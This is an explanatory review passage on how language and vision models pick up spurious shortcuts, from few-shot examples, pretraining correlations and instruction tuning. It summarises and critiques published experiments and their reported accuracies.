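Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, but a model that learns a task from the examples in its prompt may also learn their flaws. Brown and colleagues' argument for few-shot prompting therefore depends partly on how readily models follow accidental patterns in a small sample.

### How a few examples can fit several rules

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a task called Hindsight Neglect. The prompt contains ten solved questions about whether someone was right to take a bet. The intended rule is to work out the bet's expected value, the average gain or loss if the person took it many times. A shortcut is to check whether the person won. The table shows two of the examples and a test question.

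| Bet | Expected value | Outcome | Right decision, by expected value? | Right decision, by outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No | No |
| Example: 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes | Yes |
| Test: 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No | Yes |

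All ten examples have correct labels and fit both rules, so only the wording of the question favours the intended rule. That wording was enough for crowdworkers, who gave the intended answer to every question in the sample they checked.

The task's creator chose ambiguous examples on purpose, but random examples can be ambiguous too. Suppose a task has two labels and 100 irrelevant features, such as whether a text contains a comma. Each feature occurs in half of the texts, independently of the label and the other features. In a prompt with k examples that include both labels, the chance that a particular feature separates the labels perfectly is

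2 × (1/2)ᵏ.

With four examples, about 12 of the 100 features will do so on average. The average falls to 0.8 with eight examples and to 0.003 with sixteen. Large training sets have almost no perfect coincidences of this kind, so their main danger is systematic bias.

### Larger models fell for Hindsight Neglect, until they didn't

McKenzie and colleagues collected Hindsight Neglect through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Small models answered about as well as chance. Models trained with more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations began to score below chance, which suggests that they had become able to use the outcome rule but not the intended one. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and fell again with GPT-3.5.

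GPT-4 then scored 100%. Accuracy also recovered in the largest versions of PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports such a fall and recovery for six of the contest's eleven tasks. It suggests that medium-sized models can perform an easier, competing task, while the largest can perform the intended one. On several of these tasks, however, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest.

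More recent models have little trouble with Hindsight Neglect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and most of them scored near-perfectly however long they reasoned before answering. The contest's organisers had published the questions, so these models may have been trained on them, and a new task with the same structure would be a better test.

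### Planted words and sentences

In Hindsight Neglect, the misleading cue is part of the story, but Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) used cues unrelated to the task in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They wrote prompts with four examples and added either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every example that had a particular label. They then added the same cue to test texts with a different label, which would not have lowered the accuracy of a model that judged only the content.

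The table gives averages for Meta's OPT models over four datasets: two of film reviews, one of product reviews and one of offensive social media posts.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost with the word | Points lost with the sentence | Accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 | 54.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 | 51.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 | 57.3% |
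| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 | 57.1% |

The cue did little harm when it appeared only in the prompt's examples or only in the test texts. The large losses occurred when it appeared in both, so the models had linked it to the label.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their evidence is mixed. The planted word lowered OPT-13B's accuracy about twice as much as it lowered that of the smaller OPT models. The sentence lowered accuracy by similar amounts at every size, and OPT-13B remained more accurate than the two smallest models. They also compared two GPT-2 models on the review datasets. The word lowered the larger model's accuracy by 34 points on average and the smaller model's by only 1, but the smaller model had scored only 50% to 52% without the cue, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

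Results on a second task suggest the opposite. The models had to find the director's name in a question about a film, and the prompt's examples marked this name with a planted cue. In the test questions, the cue marked an actor's name instead. With one type of cue, OPT-1.3B lost 15.6 points, while the larger OPT-13B lost 6.6.

In prompts with eight examples, planting the cue sentence in one example did more damage than planting it in four. If the models were learning how well the cue predicted the label, four occurrences should have had a stronger effect than one. They may instead have copied the label of whichever example most resembled the test text.

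### Stereotyped examples and what they teach

Si and colleagues tested how the answers in a prompt affect social bias, using code-davinci-002, the OpenAI model they also used for their HANS and PAWS experiments. Their main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. For example, a text might mention a grandfather and his grandson, and the question might ask which of them struggled with a phone. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". The unambiguous version includes that information.

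| Prompt | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60.5% | 43.2% |
| Balanced examples | 96.8% | 76.0% |
| Ambiguous questions, answered "unknown" | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| Ambiguous questions, stereotyped answers | 2.6% | 97.3% |
| Ambiguous questions, answers that contradict the stereotype | 2.5% | 97.0% |
| Stereotyped answers plus an instruction to be fair | 96.6% | 51.5% |

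The eight stereotyped examples evidently cut accuracy from 96.8% to 2.6% by teaching the model to avoid "unknown", not by making it prejudiced. Examples that contradicted the stereotypes had the same effect on accuracy, and the model's answers still leaned towards stereotypes. Its bias score on ambiguous questions, where 0 means no bias and 100 means always following the stereotype, was 23.6 after these examples and 24.7 after the stereotyped ones. The examples had little influence on which person the model named, so its preference for the stereotyped answer probably came from pretraining.

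The stereotyped examples were also wrong, since the correct answer to each was "unknown". The experiment therefore shows that the model imitates wrong answers, which is different from finding an accidental pattern in correct ones.

Si and colleagues' other bias test, WinoBias, comes closer to measuring reliance on a true spurious correlation. The model has to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and the correct answer either fits or contradicts a stereotype about men's and women's occupations. The table shows results for the harder items, which require knowledge of the world. Each prompt included 16 examples with correct answers.

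| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy where the answer fits the stereotype | Accuracy where it contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard items that fit the stereotype | 93.4% | 42.4% |
| Hard items that contradict it | 50.8% | 80.8% |

Here the model did learn the direction of the pattern. Sixteen correct answers that all contradicted the stereotype reversed its bias. Balancing the examples avoided most of the problem, but moving all the examples of one kind to the end of a balanced prompt widened the gap again.

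On BBQ, Si and colleagues also tried to counteract the stereotyped examples with an instruction to treat groups equally and to choose the unknown option when information was lacking. The instruction restored accuracy on ambiguous questions to 96.6%, but accuracy on unambiguous ones fell from 97.3% to 51.5%, because the model often answered "unknown" even when the text contained the answer. Balanced examples gave better results on both kinds of question, so a developer who can choose the examples should balance them first.

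### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with skewed HANS examples

*DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used correctly labelled examples in the prompt to link a grammatical construction with a label. In one version, the examples were eight HANS pairs with the same construction, all non-entailed, and eight ordinary SNLI pairs, all entailed. The test used 2,000 HANS pairs with that construction, half of them entailed. The table shows accuracy for four of the six constructions, without examples and with these skewed examples.

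| Non-entailed pair with the construction | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, skewed | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The managers were advised by the athlete" / "The managers advised the athlete" | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| "The artists that supported the senators shouted" / "The senators shouted" | 91% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| "The managers next to the professors performed" / "The professors performed" | 89% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
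| "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" / "The tourists shouted" | 59% | 78% | 58% | 51% |

The skewed examples misled GPT-4 only on the last construction, where the label depends on the verb. "The professors knew that the students ran" entails that the students ran, but the same sentence with "believed" does not. After the skewed examples, GPT-4 answered "non-entailment" almost every time. It had not mastered this distinction beforehand, since its accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs already differed by 84 points. On the other constructions, its accuracy was nearly perfect before the skewed examples, and they did not lower it.

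The earlier illustration with prior odds predicts this for a model that already favours the intended rule. *DecodingTrust* concludes that GPT-3.5 is easier to mislead than GPT-4. This holds for most constructions, but the skewed examples that made GPT-4 worse on verbs raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 19 points.

GPT-4 was easier to mislead than GPT-3.5 in another *DecodingTrust* experiment. All 16 examples in the prompt were negative film reviews, but half of them contained the meaningless string "cf" and were labelled "positive". GPT-4 then labelled 89% of test reviews containing "cf" as positive, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. Following the string is a reasonable reading of the prompt, because it explains all the labels and sentiment does not. The more capable model was better at following it. Whether greater ability protects a model from such shortcuts seems to depend on whether the intended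 rule also fits the examples.

### Do models learn from the labels at all?

A well-known study seems to contradict these results. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples in each prompt. When they replaced the examples' correct labels with random ones, scores usually fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

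Min and colleagues found that other aspects of the examples mattered more. In most of the models they examined further, replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. They concluded that examples mainly show a model which answers are possible, what the texts look like and how to format the response.

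But random labels don't test for shortcuts, because they remove every consistent link between text and label. No alternative rule fits the examples, so nothing in them would lead a model to abandon a task it learned in pretraining. In Tang and colleagues' prompts, one simple cue predicted the label perfectly, and the test items showed whether the model had learned to use it.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, compared random labels with uniform ones on six open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to decide, for instance, whether "barks, fetches sticks" described a dog or a cat. Random labels did little harm, as in the earlier study. But when all eight examples in the prompt had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% right when seven of the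 eight labels were "cat", but 0% when all eight were.

Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Across four models, the nonsense words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and the correct answer received less than 0.2%. Liu interprets this as the models retrieving from the set of labels in the prompt, and as evidence against theories that describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference about the task. The second conclusion is less secure, because eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the next label will also be nonsense, and a person asked to continue the text might expect the same.

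The models still had the ability to give the correct answer. Liu read off the prediction each layer of Llama-3.2-1B would have produced. With uniform labels, the middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, but the upper layers then overrode that prediction. Fine-tuned image networks that relied on the background had likewise kept the features needed to recognise the birds.

Both accounts can therefore be right. Examples mostly specify the task when the model already knows it and the labels are varied, with no simple pattern. They can teach a shortcut when a single pattern fits all of them and also applies to the test item. Knowing the task gives some protection, as with GPT-4 on HANS, but not always enough. OPT-13B classified 96% of one set of film reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell by 34 points with the planted sentence.

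Liu's main experiments used plain text prompts and models without instruction training. When Liu gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct its usual chat format, the gap between uniform and balanced labels shrank to 18 points, although the benefit varied by model family. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Examples can also correct a shortcut

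Gema and colleagues gave several 2025 models information about students' habits and asked them to predict grades. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress the longer it reasoned, and its predictions became less accurate. With 16 examples of other students and their grades, it kept relying mainly on study hours. All the models made smaller errors with examples. The examples were random samples of real students, so the strongest pattern in them was usually the right one.

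In another test, the question was how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, but the prompt also included irrelevant mathematical statements. With five such statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. So a prompt can mislead a model even without solved examples, and more reasoning doesn't always help.

Developers can also add explanations to the examples in a prompt, as Ludan and colleagues did for fine-tuning. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eight examples, using explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing a few human-written ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.0% on HANS and from 42.9% to 54.0% on PAWS. The PAWS score was still lower than a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Human-written explanations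 helped about as much on PAWS but slightly lowered the HANS score.

### Training models to use examples more carefully

Ordinary pretraining doesn't deliberately teach a model to avoid relying on spurious patterns in its prompt. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this to a small network that they trained from scratch. Its input was a series of labelled Waterbirds images followed by an image to classify. A pretrained image network converted the images to lists of numbers.

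With the standard training method, the network ignored the labelled images, and its worst-group accuracy was about the same with 512 images as with 2. The task never changed during training, so the network could store a rule in its weights, and that rule could rely on the background.

Harutyunyan and colleagues made two changes. For each training series, they rearranged the numbers representing the images in a new random order, so the network had to infer what the numbers meant from the labelled images. They also removed the link between bird and background from the images to classify while keeping it in the labelled images, so training repeatedly exposed the network to a correlation that held only in its examples.

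The resulting network matched or outperformed ordinary training and group DRO on this task, but it did not perform well on new tasks that had spurious features. Training on many artificial tasks helped, and the network then handled new tasks perfectly if they came from a similar process, but less reliably if they did not. The method also requires someone to identify the spurious feature in the training data.

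Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, studied in-context fine-tuning, a related method that changes a language model's weights using prompts that contain solved examples. The aim is a model that has learned the task but can still benefit from new examples. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and converting requests into a formal representation.

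The choice of examples during training determined what the models learned. Models trained with random examples gradually stopped using them, and later gained little even from an example almost identical to the test item. Models trained with examples that always resembled the item to be solved did use them, but were more prone to copying. When Malu and colleagues tested for copying by shuffling the answers among the examples, these models more often reproduced an answer attached to an unrelated input. They also tended to do worse when no similar example was available.

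Models did best when trained on a mixture of prompts, some with only random examples, some with only similar ones, and some with random examples plus one that was likely to be similar. These models had to learn when an example was relevant, and they did well whether or not the prompt contained a close match.

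## Which shortcuts does general training itself teach?

Balancing the examples in a prompt, or leaving them out, cannot remove a shortcut that a model has already learned. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this by making an exception for correlations that are very widespread in the pretraining text. Today's chatbots also go through further general training after pretraining, which can teach them other shortcuts.

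### Mistaking a true statement for a valid conclusion

A hypothesis can be true without following from the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether language models confuse truth with entailment. They prompted Meta's LLaMA-65B, Google's PaLM-540B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with pairs from Levy/Holt, an NLI dataset in which premise and hypothesis mention the same two things and differ only in the relation they state between them. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse. Each prompt included four solved examples with explanations, because the models did badly without them.

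McKenna and colleagues then replaced the relation in each premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that Bush is a politician from Texas. After this change, almost every "entailment" answer was wrong. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. When a model had labelled the hypothesis true, it was about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly as when it had not (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). A manual check showed that 9.6% of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, so a few of the answers counted as wrong were correct.

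Another test kept the relations but changed the names, turning "India exports tons of rice" into "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". Changing the names doesn't affect whether one sentence entails another. But the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rarely mentioned names, and to 55.3% with common ones. LLaMA and PaLM also did worst with common names. The models had evidently used the original names to recall facts, although the oddness of the new sentences may explain part of the drop.

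The second shortcut uses word frequency. A specific statement usually entails a more general one, as "sprint" entails "run", and general words are more common. A model can often guess the label by checking whether the premise uses rarer words than the hypothesis. McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books. They again used random premises, and replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" so that the models could not recall facts. When the premise was rarer than the hypothesis, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment", GPT-3.5 1.8 times and PaLM 2.0 times.

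The table shows the models' scores on unaltered Levy/Holt pairs, split by whether each shortcut gives the right label. A score of 0 means guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Truth of the hypothesis fits the label | It doesn't fit | Word frequency fits the label | It doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

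Relying on known facts lowered scores far more than relying on word frequency did, though the size of the effect depends on the dataset. On the first RTE dataset, GPT-3.5's score fell by 37.1 points when truth and label disagreed, while PaLM's fell by only 3.7.

The wording of the question seems unlikely to fully explain the models' answers. The question in Levy/Holt is "Given [premise], is it true that [hypothesis]?", and "yes" is a natural answer if the hypothesis is true anyway. But the prompts offered entailment, neutral and contradiction as answers, and the solved examples explained the task. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge also made little difference.

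LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so McKenna and colleagues attribute both shortcuts to pretraining. Their finding is good evidence for the exception that Brown and colleagues made. The shortcuts don't depend on the habits of crowdworkers, and they work well enough in ordinary text for a model to learn them there.

### Why more data from the same sources may not help

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, describe a simple data model that helps to explain why a correlation can survive any amount of pretraining. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background c is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it agrees with y with probability p. The bird's appearance gives a noisy signal x, which equals y on average and has standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that the bird is a waterbird are

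2x/σ² + c · ln(p / (1 − p)).

As in Gardner and colleagues' model of biased datasets, collecting more data from the same source does not change the bias. The probability p stays the same, and so does the background's weight in the best prediction.

If p is 0.95 and σ is 1, the background contributes −2.94 for a waterbird on land, so x has to exceed 1.47 for the prediction to be right, although its average is only 1. Even the best predictor recognises just 32% of such birds. If σ is 0.5, it recognises 90% of them with the same biased data. A model that gets a clearer signal from the bird relies less on the background. Larger models and cleaner data could help in this way, and so could more data if it teaches the model to recognise birds better.

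CLIP learns by matching images with their captions, which can worsen its reliance on shortcuts. If nearly all images captioned "waterbird" also show water, the captions "waterbird" and "water" appear with nearly the same images, and the model may represent them almost identically. Setlur and colleagues proved that, if the bird signal is noisy enough, a zero-shot classifier trained this way does worse than guessing on birds against an unusual background, even with unlimited pretraining data. Their proof assumes linear networks, captions that describe only the bird or only the background, and the same correlation in pretraining as in the task. Web captions are more varied, so the result shows only that more data does not always help.

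Data from a new source can change p, but it can also introduce a new correlation. *When More is Less* (2023) examined this with medical data from several hospitals. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can predict the disease from signs of which hospital the data came from. Balancing the disease rates between two hospitals often, but not always, improved accuracy in the worst-performing group.

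### Do larger pretrained models rely on such cues less?

Setlur and colleagues also tested real models, comparing zero-shot prompting with ordinary training on four tasks. For the two image tasks, they used CLIP for both methods, and ordinary training fitted only a classifier on its features. For the two language tasks, they compared a prompted Llama 2 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. In their version of CelebA, the model predicts gender, and hair colour is the misleading cue.

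| Task and cue | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, worst group | Trained, average | Trained, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 92.0% | 59.4% | 98.8% | 70.7% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 81.1% | 77.7% | 95.0% | 54.8% |
| CivilComments, people mentioned | 85.8% | 59.3% | 92.4% | 61.4% |
| MNLI, negation | 84.8% | 76.5% | 87.7% | 67.3% |

They conclude that zero-shot and few-shot models are no better than ordinarily trained ones when a spurious correlation breaks down. Their results are more mixed. In the worst group, zero-shot prompting did worse on Waterbirds and slightly worse on CivilComments, but 9 points better on MNLI and 23 points better on CelebA. The MNLI result can't be credited to prompting, because the two models also differ in size and pretraining. A fairer conclusion is that prompting does not reliably protect a model against spurious correlations.

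Adding 128 solved examples to the prompt raised average accuracy on the language tasks, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CivilComments and fell on MNLI. Instructing the model to ignore the cue had mixed results, raising worst-group accuracy by 9 points on CelebA but lowering it by 6 on CivilComments.

Setlur and colleagues then compared Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and CLIP models of three sizes. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened as the models improved. All Pythia models learned from the same text, so the language comparison tests the effect of model size, not the amount of data.

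These models were good at recognising the cue itself, with worst-group accuracy between 87% and 95%. Setlur and colleagues therefore used them to label the cue in each training example, which still requires someone to name the cue first. They then used the labels to train a classifier with group DRO. It reached 91.1% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 81.3% on MNLI, close to the results with human labels for the cue.

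Size did help in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animals. Wang and colleagues sorted the photographs by background and kept the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst for each animal. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, but only 70.9% of those on grass. The team then tested many other models.

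| Model, from smaller to larger within CLIP | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
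| ViT-B/16, not CLIP | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Training on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many captioned images as LAION-400M, hardly changed the drop. Larger models and filtered data reduced it much more. We would expect this if p stays the same while the model gets better at recognizing the animal.

The ImageNet model's small drop doesn't show that CLIP is less robust in general. Wang and colleagues chose the photographs by a CLIP model's errors, which puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage, much as ANLI did with RoBERTa. They did this deliberately because most earlier tests had targeted the errors of ImageNet models and so favoured CLIP. CLIP and ImageNet models probably have different weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that 89 image models tended to struggle with spurious features in the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models,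 and that zero-shot CLIP models resembled the others least.

The hard photographs may also be difficult for reasons other than the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals and placed them on plain grey. CLIP's drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without any background. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes an outline of the animal as an extra input, and 15.2 points of its 17.0-point drop remained. This second test is less informative because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input. The grey cut-outs suggest that CLIP uses backgrounds, but that its drop on CounterAnimal overstates how much.

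Other tests of CLIP suggest that the amount of data is not decisive. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. A variant, CLIPpy, was less sensitive to the background after training on only 12 million images, although its design also differs from CLIP's. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models did better still. But CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing inside an image. Neuhaus and colleagues found that, among models tested on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to be less vulnerable to spurious features.

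### How cues from pretraining reach a fine-tuned model

Pretraining can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another in the same model. In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Waterbirds with networks of the same design trained only on Waterbirds. They estimated how much each training image influenced each prediction, then looked for test images on which the two kinds of network relied on different training images. One group of these test images showed yellow landbirds, and another showed landbirds with human faces in the background.

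To check that these features affected predictions, Shah and colleagues pasted yellow squares and faces into other test images. A yellow square raised the probability of "landbird" by 12 points in the networks without pretraining and lowered it by 4 in the pretrained ones. A face raised it by up to 4 points in the pretrained networks and lowered it by 1 in those without pretraining. These effects are modest, but the two kinds of network had the same fine-tuning data and settings, so the differences come from pretraining.

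The link between faces and landbirds probably comes from Waterbirds itself. Pretraining may only have made the networks better at detecting faces, which let them use a correlation that the other networks missed. Broader pretraining gives a model more features it could use to solve a task properly, but also more it could use as shortcuts.

A model can also inherit a spurious rule directly, and clean fine-tuning data may not remove it. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, restate a result by Xue and coworkers for a model that predicts

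w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is a spurious feature and x₂ a useful one. If x₁ is 0 in every fine-tuning example, w₁ never changes, for the same reason that training left part of the starting weights untouched in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' proof.

Suppose the right answer is x₂, and pretraining has left the model with a weight of 0.5 on x₁ and 0.2 on x₂. Fine-tuning raises the weight on x₂ to 1, and the model gets every training example right, but the weight on x₁ is still 0.5. For a new input with x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 1, the model predicts −0.5 instead of 1.

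The result assumes a linear model, no penalty that shrinks unused weights, and fine-tuning data in which the spurious feature never appears. If the feature appears equally often with each label, it causes errors that push its weight towards zero. Balanced data can therefore correct an inherited shortcut that would persist if the feature were absent. A developer who deletes every mention of gender from the fine-tuning examples might preserve a bias that balanced mentions would have reduced.

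Roh and colleagues add that fine-tuning data can teach a model a second shortcut. A pretrained model might associate ducks with ponds, then learn from the fine-tuning images that ducks are white. They also fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products. On shifted data, it did worse than both the pretrained model and one trained from scratch. This result fits their explanation, but they did not identify which features caused the errors.

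### Instruction tuning and human feedback

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a chatbot on many tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning). Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give answers people prefer. *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) attributes shortcuts to these two stages.

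They compared models with and without such training on 1,000 HANS pairs. In half of the pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis. They measured reliance on the overlap shortcut as the difference in accuracy between the two halves.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Lead on entailed pairs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 56.7% | 1.0 |
| Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA after instruction tuning | 16 | 49.6% | 40.1 |
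| T5-XXL | 0 | 69.5% | none |
| Flan-T5-XXL, which is T5 after instruction tuning | 0 | 72.6% | 54.8 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 16 | 63.0% | none |
| ChatGPT | 16 | 75.4% | 15.9 |

The difference between the two halves is much larger after the additional training in all three pairs of models, but LLaMA scored close to chance. A model that guesses at random does equally badly on both halves, so the lack of a difference doesn't show that LLaMA didn't use the shortcut. Alpaca was also guessing, but it favored "entailment", and this preference may have been unrelated to word overlap. Testing it on sentence pairs with little overlap would have shown whether the two were related.

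T5 and Flan-T5 provide the best evidence. Flan-T5's scores imply that it got almost all entailed pairs right but only about 45% of non-entailed pairs, whereas T5 must have got at least 69.5% of non-entailed pairs right. Instruction tuning seems to have made this model more biased. It may have learned crowdworkers' artifacts from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI included in the Flan collection. But this is only one pair of models, and T5's good result depended on the prompt format. Its accuracy fell to exactly 50% when Sun and colleagues put 16 examples in the prompt.

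The study can't show what human feedback contributed, because ChatGPT and GPT-3 davinci differ in other ways too. It also can't show that pretraining is harmless. LLaMA-65B and PaLM relied on known facts and word frequency without any instruction tuning. Megatron-Turing NLG, which had only pretraining, relied on overlap by default, according to its developers. Different training stages could teach different shortcuts or strengthen the same one.

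Sun and colleagues also tried to make the task look unfamiliar. With 64 HANS examples in the prompt and the usual task description, ChatGPT's accuracy was 24.8 points higher on entailed pairs than on non-entailed ones. The gap shrank to 2.4 points when they removed the description, and to 0.5 when they also replaced "yes" and "no" with the meaningless labels "A4" and "B6". Overall accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%, so the gap did not shrink just because ChatGPT did worse on entailed pairs. The shortcut evidently depended on the familiar wording. ChatGPT could have learned to link the two in instruction tuning, as Sun and colleagues think, or from similar questions on the web.

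### When sentence structure stands in for meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied another shortcut that instruction data can teach, in which a model links the grammatical structure of a request with its subject matter. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of fact. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical structure; facts about countries, for example, always took a form like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

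To separate structure from meaning, they changed one and tried to keep the other. For the question "Where is Paris located?", they give these variants:

- With synonyms, "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" keeps both structure and meaning.
- With antonyms, "Where is Paris undefined?" keeps the structure but changes the meaning.
- With random words, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" keeps only the sequence of word types.
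- The paraphrase "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" keeps the meaning but changes the structure.

They made the same changes to the training statements and asked the models to complete them. They also put each kind of fact into a structure that belonged to another kind. In the table, the first score is for the fact's own structure and the second is for a borrowed one. A perfect score is 1.

| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
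|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Antonyms hardly lowered the scores, so whether a sentence affirmed or denied a connection made little difference to the models. Borrowed structures roughly halved the scores at every model size, although larger models handled paraphrases better. Scores were also low when random words filled the same pattern, so structure alone was not enough for a high score.

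The experiment makes the shortcut unusually useful. The training statements all indicate only that two things are related, so the structure is the best clue to whether the model should name a country, a genre or an employer. Relying on it is reasonable given that data, and a model would have less reason to do so if the request specified the kind of answer needed.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in models they had not fine-tuned, using instructions from the Flan collection. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, they tested instructions reworded with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 when the instruction's structure suited the item and 0.48 when it did not. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 1.00 to 0.44 and GPT-4o's from 0.69 to 0.36, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both cases. On e-SNLI, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.44 to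 0.21, but Llama-4-Maverick's fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

These drops are partly a result of the method. Shaib and colleagues counted a structure as suitable for an item if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unsuitable otherwise. A model that fails with one wording is likely to fail again with synonyms, whatever the reason for its first error. Shaib and colleagues also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these instructions.

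## Do current large models still exploit dataset artifacts, or have they seen the tests?

SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI have been public for years, so a model's web training data may include their test items, a problem researchers call contamination. A high score can therefore come from memorizing test items, exploiting artifacts or understanding the sentences.

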